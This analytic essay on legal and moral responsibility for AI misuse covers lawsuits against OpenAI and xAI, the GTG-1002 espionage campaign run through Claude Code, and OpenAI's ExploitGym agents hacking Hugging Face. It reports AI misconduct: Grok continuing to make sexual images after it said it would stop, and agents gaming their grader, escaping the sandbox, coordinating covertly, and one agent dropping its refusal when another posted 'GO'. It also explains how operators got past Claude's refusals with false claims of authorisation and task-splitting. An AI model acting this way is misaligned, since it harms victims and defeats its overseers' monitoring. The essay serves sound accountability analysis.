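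On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured six. On 1 June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (2026) alleges that a student, Phoenix Ikner, carried out the attack after asking ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, when the student union was busiest, and what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. It also alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun minutes before he used it.

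These events take up seven of the 171 paragraphs before the legal claims. The rest cover suicides, children's data, addiction, false answers, Altman's honesty and other subjects, and the claims are similarly varied.

| Count | Legal claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive trade practices | OpenAI promoted a dangerous and unreliable product as safe and trustworthy |
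| 4 | Unfair trade practice | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI and Altman tested too little and ignored warnings |
| 7 | Strict liability for defective design | ChatGPT is less safe than users expect, and safer designs were feasible |
| 8 | Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn that ChatGPT might suggest violence or self-harm |
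| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation (OpenAI only) | OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms health and safety throughout the state |

None of the ten counts is for aiding and abetting, although the complaint uses that phrase about ChatGPT several times. The state was probably wise to leave that claim out. After *Taamneh*, it would have had to show that OpenAI consciously took part in the shooting, and it doesn't claim that anybody at the company knew what Ikner was planning.

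The state has less to prove for negligence. It quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes if users prompted it badly. The warning is good evidence that OpenAI could foresee this kind of misuse, and another example of a laboratory's disclosures helping the people who sue it. The state also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test a later model, GPT-4o, so that OpenAI could launch it a day before a Google product. But the complaint does not include Ikner in its list of people who came to harm, or did harm, after using GPT-4o. A jury would need further evidence to connect the hurried tests with this shooting.

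Causation is also hard to establish. Ikner could have learned how his handgun worked from its manual and found out when the student union was busy by observing it. The state might have a stronger argument that ChatGPT made the idea of a massacre seem more practical to him by discussing its publicity value as an ordinary topic. That is plausible, but it would be hard to prove because he had allegedly brought up the subject himself.

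OpenAI's public answer repeats the old defence of general-purpose tools almost word for word. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes the company calling ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool" and pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who use it honestly every day. The company also said that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime and that OpenAI works continuously on detecting harmful intent. Its point about general, honest use is true and would be a strong reply to a charge of aiding and abetting, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI tested the tool properly.

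By mid-September the only reported ruling was on which court would hear the case. OpenAI had moved it to federal court in July, arguing that the count about children's data rests on a federal privacy statute. A federal judge sent it back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Separately, Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him personally. If that argument succeeds, he will be dismissed from the case even if the state's allegations about his decisions are all true.

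On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary order against OpenAI. The order would bar the company from developing new models without safeguards and approval from independent outsiders, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion cites Altman's calls for governments to act and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. California has brought a separate suit over autonomous agents. But calling for regulation of an industry is not an admission that a particular product is defective, and outside approval of future models would not change how current ones answer questions about guns. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models. The judge had not yet ruled on the request when FOX 13's *Florida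 attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* appeared.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Counts 7 and 8 can succeed only if ChatGPT is a product. Strict liability developed around physical goods such as cars and bottles, and courts have generally not extended it to services or ideas. The Florida Attorney General addresses this in one sentence, by asserting that ChatGPT is a product under Florida's liability law. The complaint also describes ChatGPT as an online service, as the count about children's data requires. Something can be both a product and a service, but a judge will want a reason to treat ChatGPT as both.

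In the best-known American case on the question, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to identify edible mushrooms, and they sued the publisher. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, reasoning that strict liability for ideas would deter people from publishing them. It distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, which it considered more like a compass.

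In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. The judge let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. By that standard, a missing age check is a product defect if it makes the app unsafe, while an accurate explanation of how a handgun works seems closer to the ideas in the encyclopedia.

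This line is hard to apply to a chatbot because its answers also result from its design. OpenAI trains its models to answer some requests and refuse others, so when ChatGPT refuses is as much a feature of the app as an age check. Unlike an encyclopedia, the app can detect that a user has just asked how many people he must kill to become famous. I think this is the best argument for treating ChatGPT as a product in a case like Ikner's, since the complaint would then be about how the app responds to evidence of danger, and the accuracy or offensiveness of any one answer would matter much less.

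Florida doesn't develop this argument very far. To show a design defect, it relies partly on what ordinary users expect and partly on whether the risks outweigh the benefits, and it says that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot. But the alternative it describes is ChatGPT without the harmful features and with more safety testing. It complains most about flattery, memory of earlier conversations and attempts to keep people talking, which are plainly relevant to the suicides, but it is less clear how any of them contributed to the shooting. A more useful alternative would be a chatbot that considers the whole conversation and stops helping when questions about guns, crowds and fame from killing appear together. It would sometimes refuse to help a crime novelist too, but that is a minor drawback.

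OpenAI can also invoke the First Amendment. In a separate federal suit, the widow of one of the men who died has argued that the amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If ChatGPT's answers count as protected speech, a court would be reluctant to punish OpenAI for an accurate one. The amendment would help OpenAI less against a claim about age checks or the lack of a warning, so here too plaintiffs do better to challenge ChatGPT's design than its words. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before Congress, would at least settle whether AI systems are products by defining them as such.

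### Public nuisance and consumer protection

A public nuisance is an interference with something that everybody shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. The state can sue over one without proving each victim's injury or that ChatGPT is a product. Remedies include a court order requiring the defendant to end the harm at its own expense.

The Florida Attorney General defines a nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Alcohol and motorways would meet that definition, so the nuisance claim depends almost entirely on the state's further allegation that OpenAI behaved unreasonably. Critics of nuisance suits fear that judges will use them to regulate whole industries. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company had no control over the pills once it had sold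 them.

That objection doesn't help OpenAI, which still controls ChatGPT and could change its behaviour for every user in Florida at any time. A recent case against Meta is therefore a more useful comparison, because Meta also runs its own services, Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta, on top of a $375 million jury penalty (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). The decision doesn't bind Florida courts, but it shows that a nuisance claim can succeed against an online service.

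The consumer-protection counts may be the greater threat to OpenAI, though they have attracted less attention. The New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations, with a maximum penalty of $5,000 each. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the same number would cost OpenAI up to $750 million. To win these penalties, the state would have to prove unfair or misleading practices, but not that ChatGPT caused anybody's death, so the case could leave responsibility for the shooting undecided.

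### The school shooting in British Columbia

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. Two of the victims were family members, and the others were five students and an education assistant at the secondary school. On 21 September the province and the school district sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, seeking the cost of a new school, among other things.

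The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the complaint says that staff who reviewed the conversations found a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided that the case did not meet their standard of a "credible and imminent" threat. The company closed the account, but the shooter continued with a second one.

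The suit's eight counts include product defect and aiding and abetting, but its central accusation is that OpenAI failed to warn the police. The plaintiffs write that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

This accusation would make sense even if ChatGPT had no design fault and had told the shooter nothing useful. Most people would blame a hotel cleaner who found plans for a massacre in a guest's room and kept quiet, even though she had done nothing to help with the plans. Suppliers of general tools are easy to excuse because they don't know which of their customers are dangerous, but if the allegation is true, OpenAI's reviewers had identified a dangerous customer. A warning about that person would not have made the tool less useful for anyone else.

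In these cases, the law often requires less than morality does. American courts don't generally require people to protect strangers from a third person's crime unless a special relationship creates that duty. The most famous exception comes from California, where the province sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the state's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. People confide in ChatGPT much as they might in a therapist, which is a reason to extend the rule to OpenAI. But OpenAI has not agreed to treat anyone, and conversations about violent scenarios may not identify a victim.

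The plaintiffs might do better with another rule, which requires anyone who takes on the job of protecting others to do it with reasonable care. OpenAI employed people to look for dangerous users and then allegedly overruled them. The drawback of this rule, as with the testing of dangerous models, is that a company could avoid liability under it by never looking.

Whether a lower standard for calling the police would be better depends partly on how many harmless people would be reported. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers judge 1,000 users a year to be credible risks, and that five of them will attack someone if nobody reports them. Reporting all 1,000 sends the police to 995 people who would have hurt nobody, which is probably worth it to stop even one or two school shootings. Reporting 100,000 people to find the same five probably wouldn't be, especially if troubled users stopped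 talking to anyone. OpenAI is better placed than anyone else to supply the real numbers. But the allegation here is that trained reviewers had already read the conversations and recommended a report, which would make this case one of the easier ones to decide.

OpenAI defended its decision partly by citing the shooter's privacy. But Tom's Hardware notes that the company's privacy policy for Canadian users already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, which doesn't establish legal fault but makes the decision harder to defend.

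The plaintiffs must also prove that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. This is a serious difficulty, because the police might have found nothing they could act on. A court might find it easier to blame OpenAI for the second account, because the company held the user's name and email address and the general location of both accounts, which may have been enough to connect them.

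The aiding-and-abetting count looks much weaker. Cox won even though it kept serving customers it had been told were breaking the law. OpenAI closed the account, which suggests it did not want the customer to succeed. OpenAI had not yet responded to the suit when Tom's Hardware reported on it, and may argue that the case belongs in Canada. People affected by the shooting had already filed 37 other suits in the United States.

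### Sexual images from Grok

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI in New York in January 2026. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, she alleges that users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress her in photographs, and that it made and posted the resulting images. She says that one of the photographs showed her at 14, and that when she objected, Grok replied that it would stop but kept producing more images. She did not sue the users. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there.

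The old defence that the user chose to cause the harm is weaker for Grok's images than for either of the shootings, because the image is itself the harm. At Florida State University, the gunman still had to carry out an attack after talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's defence rests mainly on that later choice. When Grok posts a sexual image of a woman, it injures her without any further act by anyone. The user's choice came before xAI's system completed the act, so it is odd to call that choice an intervening act.

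xAI can reply that the user is the real author, as someone who made the same image with photo-editing software would be. Few people would blame the maker of the software. But editing software leaves the work to its user, who needs some skill and time. Grok is closer to a retouching shop that takes orders, and a shop that undressed strangers in photographs whenever a customer asked would share the blame with its customers.

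Another possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 American statute that bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that others provided. It protects X when a user uploads a picture. The defence is weaker when xAI's own system makes the picture, though xAI could still argue that the user provided the photograph and the idea.

There are good practical reasons for suing only xAI. The users may be anonymous, scattered and poor, and stopping one would leave the others free to continue. But they wanted the images, and most of the moral blame for each one belongs to the person who asked for it. If xAI had to pay for all the damage, it would be paying partly for what users did. Still, xAI was the only party that could have stopped all of them, and refusing to undress real people would have barely affected honest users. X announced such a restriction in January 2026, so the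 precaution was evidently feasible. European lawmakers have gone further by deciding to ban systems that generate such images.

St. Clair might also try to show inducement, as the plaintiffs did against Grokster. xAI had promoted a "spicy" setting for adult images. That alone wouldn't prove inducement, since adults may lawfully make sexual pictures of imaginary people, and advertising a setting for that is different from encouraging users to undress a real person. But if she can show that xAI learned what users were doing and kept the feature because it attracted attention, its position would be much worse morally, and perhaps legally.

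### The same image made at home

If a user instead downloaded an open-weight image model and made the same picture from St. Clair's photograph on their own computer, the developer would never see the request, so it couldn't refuse it or respond when she objected. Nearly all the responsibility would then lie with the user, and the developer would be in something like Sony's position after selling a Betamax.

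Before release, the developer could have left sexual images out of the training data, as Stability AI largely did with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Many users complained, and some kept the older version. Leaving out the data also makes a model somewhat worse at drawing people, and users can restore its ability to make sexual images with further training. The precaution is worth taking for a new model, but it achieves much less than a refusal by Grok, which users can't remove.

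Someone who publishes an add-on for undressing people in images is in a worse legal position than the model's developer because the add-on is, in the language of *Cox*, tailored to the misuse. An app that does nothing else would probably fail even the generous test in *Sony*, since it is hard to think of a substantial lawful use for it. Calling the underlying model general-purpose helps its developer, but not the person who turned it into this app.

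The comparison complicates St. Clair's argument. The injury to her is the same whether the user made the picture with a model at home or asked Grok for it, and if courts hold only hosted services liable, some users will move to models that nobody can supervise. Neither point is a good reason to excuse xAI. Most people who asked Grok probably wouldn't have bothered to install a model, and a picture made at home doesn't automatically appear on a social network in reply to her posts.

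### Replies, refusals and records

ChatGPT resembles a video recorder in that people use it for many lawful purposes and OpenAI doesn't choose among them. The old defence fits best when a request looks innocent and nothing else in the conversation suggests otherwise. For example, many Americans own handguns, and an owner who asks how the safety works is being careful. If Ikner had asked ChatGPT only that, blaming OpenAI would be like blaming whoever wrote the gun's manual.

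But Sony had no further contact with buyers after selling them a machine, whereas OpenAI's system composes a new reply to every message, which gives OpenAI repeated chances to notice that something is wrong. Cox also had a continuing relationship with its customers, but its main remedy was to cut off the internet for a whole household, including relatives who had done nothing wrong. A chatbot can decline one request and still help with the next. The usual excuse for makers of general tools, that they can't stop criminals without stopping everyone, is therefore much weaker for a hosted chatbot.

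OpenAI's records of conversations also bear on its responsibility, though less than plaintiffs may suggest, because there are an enormous number of them and no employee knows what most of them say. However, software can search them for signs of danger, and since 2024 ChatGPT has been able to refer to a user's earlier conversations to personalise its answers. Because OpenAI already uses past conversations to make its product more attractive, it can hardly claim that using them for safety is impossible.

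How much evidence a company should need before it acts depends on what it plans to do. A mistaken refusal wastes a few minutes of a novelist's time, while a mistaken report could bring armed police to the novelist's door. It is reasonable to expect a chatbot to refuse on fairly weak evidence, and the company to have much better evidence before it calls the police. On the facts alleged in Florida, OpenAI had enough evidence to refuse but probably not enough to report anyone. In British Columbia, its own reviewers thought they had enough evidence to do both.

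## An espionage campaign that combined Claude with open-source security tools

The chatbots in those lawsuits answered questions or made pictures. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can also run other programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how spies used it to break into computer networks. Most of the programs it ran for them were free tools that security professionals use every day.

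### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November. It called the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of dangerous abilities, testified that the group had an elaborate system for hiding its connections, chose targets that matched known Chinese ones, and kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking.

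The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A person chose each target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and, where it got in, searched the data for anything valuable. The operators approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

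Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Graham compared this to a ten-person team under one manager. Claude also made things up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

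The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures a share of the work and is little help in assigning responsibility, because the remaining 10 to 20 per cent included the decisions to go ahead.

### What outsiders doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Anthropic had not named any of the open-source tools or published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could look for on their own networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". The article adds that Volexity, a security firm, had published such traces a month earlier in a report on another group that seemed to be using AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that open models would be "regulated out of existence". The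 researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Others doubted that Claude had worked so independently. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can" (quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*).

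The complaint about missing traces is fair. Graham testified that Anthropic had shared them with partners, including other laboratories, but other organisations still had nothing to search for. Later evidence has weakened the doubts about what agents can do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the British institute's simulated 32-step network attack in April 2026. That result doesn't confirm what an earlier Claude did in September 2025, and the public still has to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of it.

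Anthropic's motives are also more mixed than the charge of marketing suggests. Claiming that Claude did a large share of the work advertises the product, but it also implies that the company contributed more to the espionage. If the sceptics are right, the operators did more of the work and Anthropic is less responsible.

### The operators and Anthropic

The operators meet every test of responsibility. They picked the victims, lied to get past Claude's refusals and approved the attacks. Happe and colleagues argue that someone who delegates a task to an agent stays responsible for what it foreseeably does. They also point out that requiring human approval, a common safeguard for agents, protects honest operators from accidents but doesn't stop criminals, who will approve the harmful actions. GTG-1002's approvals prevented no harm, but they make it hard for the operators to claim that the software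 went further than they wanted.

Anthropic's contribution was to reduce the skilled labour needed for the attacks. A state can hire hackers, so it did not need Claude to spy on anyone, but one operator who can do the work of ten people can attack more organisations at once. Graham thought the group had probably chosen Claude because it was good at programming and working on its own, and he expected many other models to be capable of the same attack soon. Claude therefore probably had fewer substitutes in September 2025 than it would have today, when such a group could also run a strong open-weight model.

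Anthropic can't claim that the harm was unforeseeable. In August 2025 it had reported an earlier case, identified in June, in which someone used Claude to break into networks under closer human direction. Anthropic also says its tests had shown models' hacking abilities doubling in six months. It didn't know who these customers were and didn't want them to succeed, so it neither intended nor knew about this particular crime. But it had already described the risk of such a crime, so the spies' free choice is a weak defence for the company.

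It is harder to say what Anthropic could reasonably have done. The operators falsely claimed to have permission. Professional penetration testers, who break into systems at the owner's request to find weak points, normally have that permission in writing. A supplier could ask for evidence of it before letting an agent attack a live network, and Happe and colleagues recommend thorough checks on the customers of any model with offensive abilities. Honest testers would lose some time and a state could forge the documents, but forging permission from 30 companies and agencies would take more work than making a false claim in a prompt.

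### Why people accept security-testing tools

The open-source developers are in a different position, although some of them know more about crime than most programmers do. A network scanner lists the machines on a network and the programs they run. A password cracker guesses passwords so that an administrator can see which ones are too weak. Attackers want the same information, and anyone who develops a password cracker must know that.

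People accept these tools mainly because defenders can't fix weaknesses they can't find. The profession has argued for decades about how to publish dangerous knowledge, and Happe and colleagues describe two main camps. Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw or tool openly to force companies to act, while supporters of responsible disclosure first warn the company privately and give it time to fix the flaw. Both camps expect to publish eventually. A similar argument about teaching people to hack led to teaching it under codes of conduct, supervision and certification.

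Governments have tried stricter rules. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list of controlled exports. Researchers and software companies objected that this would hinder routine work, such as reporting a software flaw to someone in another country. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it.

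This acceptance has limits. Happe and colleagues say that, on the principle of doing no harm, an author should withhold a tool that makes attacks much easier without helping defence to a similar degree. The benefit also depends on defenders repairing the flaws that are found. Michael Coates, who invests in security companies, told the House hearing that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. For flaws on a government list of urgent ones, attackers can achieve mass exploitation within a median of five days. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that a tool which only finds weaknesses may help attackers first.

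The developers of ordinary scanners bear little blame for GTG-1002. They foresaw criminal use in general, as Anthropic did, but unlike Anthropic they had no user accounts to close, could not see how people used their programs, and supplied tools that the spies could easily have replaced.

### When a model runs the tools

One possible objection is that developers of security tools used to rely on an informal safeguard, the years of training needed to use their programs well, and that an agent removes it. Happe and colleagues take this seriously. They say older tools were limited in at least one of three ways, by what they could do, what they could damage, or who could use them. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, could be used by many more people, but its attacks were fixed and its operator still chose the target. An agent can loosen all three limits at once, because it picks its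 own methods, may affect systems that nobody had in mind, and takes instructions from people with little training.

The author of a scanner has done nothing new, since the code runs the same way whether a person or a model starts it. Free scanners had been available for many years. GTG-1002 needed something to run many of them against many organisations at once, and Claude provided that. The change in responsibility therefore falls mostly on the supplier of the model.

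Responsibility also falls on whoever writes the software that connects a model to the tools. In this case that was largely the operators, who built their own framework on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other programs. As the author of that standard, Anthropic is in much the same position as the author of a scanner, because the standard can be used to connect a model to a calendar or to a password cracker.

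Some researchers publish complete hacking agents to help defenders prepare. Happe and Cito have published one called cochise, and newer models raised its success rate by a factor of 16 to 25. They and Wachter imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best safeguards available. A user later replaces the tool's model with a stronger one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. They think it would be wrong to blame the toolmaker, who had neither the knowledge nor the power to prevent this.

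That seems right for the case as they describe it, but few real toolmakers will be able to use the excuse for long. After a jump of that size, anyone who releases a hacking agent should expect stronger models, even if the exact failure surprises them. Someone who writes a program that exploits one flaw can warn the company concerned and hold the program back until the flaw is fixed, but this won't work for a general agent because there is no particular flaw to report. Happe and colleagues instead ask authors to say which models they tested, what the agent will refuse, and what it can't reliably refuse.

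### Floridi's distributed responsibility

To explain why toolmakers might be responsible at all, Happe and colleagues draw on a theory from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016). Most accounts of responsibility rely on tests of control and knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains. Floridi starts from the harm instead. He is interested in harm that arises from many small acts, none of them wrong in itself, so that no individual is guilty.

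He proposes identifying the harm, finding everyone whose actions helped to cause it, and treating each of them as fully responsible, whatever they knew or intended. These people then change what they do, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable. He borrows the idea from the training of neural networks, in which a program works backwards from an error and adjusts the connections that produced it. Everyone must know the rule in advance, so that each has a reason to be careful and restrain the others. The aim is to prevent harm rather than punish.

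Full responsibility is only the default, and Floridi uses two Dutch court cases to show when it does not apply. Dutch law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined them, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. On one river, up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth tied up, the court ruled in 1931 that it alone was responsible, because the others could hardly move.

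Happe and colleagues apply the default to hacking agents, writing that the user ordinarily has the main responsibility but that full responsibility may extend to the developers and researchers who work on such agents. If the default covered everyone who helped cause GTG-1002's break-ins, it would include Anthropic and the developer of every scanner Claude ran.

Floridi's theory fits this case imperfectly, because breaking into a bank's computers is already wrong and blaming the operators requires no new theory. Claude's tasks each looked innocent, like the harmless acts Floridi describes, but the operators had deliberately split the attack into those tasks and could see the whole. His theory is better suited to attacks that no human directed.

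### Whether it blames too many people

If the author of a scanner is fully responsible for the espionage, then so is the author of every library the scanner uses, and perhaps their teachers too. Calling so many people responsible gives none of them guidance on what to do. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* makes the related objection that calling responsibility distributed does not settle how to distribute it, since some parties may be more responsible than others.

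On a rival view, a person's responsibility shrinks as their part becomes less critical. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) explains a measure devised by Chockler and Halpern. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to none, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or one-sixth. If the vote is 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. By the same reasoning, a scanner with five equally good substitutes would get one-sixth. This matches the intuition that interchangeable tools matter little. But with enough substitutes, every supplier's share approaches zero, and Floridi's complaint is that nobody is then responsible for a problem everyone shares.

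Floridi answers the charge of unfairness by accepting that responsibility is sometimes just bad luck and, more convincingly, by arguing that advance notice lets people adjust. He also allows responsibility to vary with a person's ability to avoid the outcome. By that measure, the scanner's developer is like the owners of the three moored boats, while Anthropic is more like a cyclist who could have dropped back, because it can close an account at any time.

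This is sensible but concedes a lot, because responsibility now depends almost entirely on the ability to prevent harm. The default mainly adds a duty to explain one's actions. That is a fair demand on a company with logs and investigators, but a volunteer might prefer to stop publishing. Floridi recognises this danger and suggests incentives and insurance against it. The danger is serious here because the most careful volunteers would probably leave first, and small organisations depend on their free tools.

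Another answer to the objection is to divide up the consequences. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes holding different parties accountable in different ways, such as criminal punishment, compensation, damage to a career or public disapproval. In the case of GTG-1002, the operators could face prison if caught, Anthropic could have a duty to check its customers and perhaps to pay compensation, and researchers who publish hacking agents could face review by colleagues. The author of an ordinary scanner would only have to maintain it properly.

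### Anthropic's detection and disclosure

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack that it could confirm. An automated system flagged the activity and people investigated. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its detection and published an unflattering account of the campaign, in which a simple lie had defeated its safeguards. This response is good evidence of care, and it compares well with what the plaintiffs allege about OpenAI and the shooter in British Columbia. A scanner's developer could not have taken any of these steps.

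The campaign is evidence mostly of how Anthropic responded once the attacks had begun. Anthropic detected them after the spies had already entered some organisations. It found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not have ended that access, so the warnings to victims probably mattered more than the bans. According to its August report, Anthropic had already added an automatic filter and a new detection method after the case it found in June, but these did not prevent the break-ins.

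Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse on this scale. It answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and that its investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from this campaign. Developers of scanners have long said much the same. It is a good argument for building such a model, but a weaker one for the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude. A scanner's developer can only choose whether to publish it, whereas Anthropic could have let anyone use Claude to study logs and repair code while asking for proof of permission before it broke into someone's network. Anthropic's quick response counts in its favour for the attacks it cut short, but much less for those that succeeded because Claude acted on the operators' claims without proof.

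## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for their ability to hack when AI agents running on those models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the library of open models. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target or wanted the attack, whereas the spies who used Claude chose their targets and lied about having permission to attack them.

### The attack

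OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and prove that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and the company had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. It wanted to know what the models could do without restrictions so that it could choose suitable safeguards before a release.

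Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared hopeless.

The sandbox included a server from which agents could install software. Agents discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another and could reach the internet by exploiting flaws that its maker didn't know about. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they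 used login details that people had left exposed online and further unknown flaws to run code on 41 of the company's servers and copy four private code repositories.

METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program grading them worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the grader would reject a flag they had not earned, so they looked for ways to fool or tamper with it. OpenAI puts more weight on another motive, finding the answers. On either account, the agents were pursuing a good score, the goal that OpenAI had set them. The attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked whether a flag had been earned.

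A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it had no authority to damage real systems, then carried on after a different agent posted the word "GO". So OpenAI's training against such conduct had some effect but did not reliably prevent it.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the dates they could examine. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions outside their remit. The investigation therefore explains a good deal about the agents but doesn't address whether OpenAI took reasonable care, on which the best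 public evidence is OpenAI's own admissions.

### The warnings

The agents had been getting around OpenAI's controls for two months before the attack, and some employees had seen them do it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on the server, then used it to reach the internet | One team noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
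| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research system | Investigated an alert, linked the agents to the attack and disclosed it |

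Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI evidently did not know that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had software that reads its models' reasoning and looks for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is the most damaging of its admissions, because monitoring would have taken little effort and, unlike switching the hacking filters back on, would not have hidden the ability that OpenAI wanted to measure.

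### No user between developer and victim

In every earlier case, the developer could point to a person who later freely chose to do harm. OpenAI cannot, because an AI agent is not a legal person, and California's 2025 statute bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted on its own. The employees who let the test continue in June were acting for OpenAI, so their decision counts as the company's.

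Other people made the attack easier. Some Hugging Face users had exposed their login details, and JFrog had shipped the server software with flaws. But these things happened before the attack, and neither was a decision to attack anyone. A thief is still responsible for stealing a car even if someone left the key in the door. JFrog also supplies general-purpose software and didn't know about the flaws, and OpenAI ran the software on its own machines.

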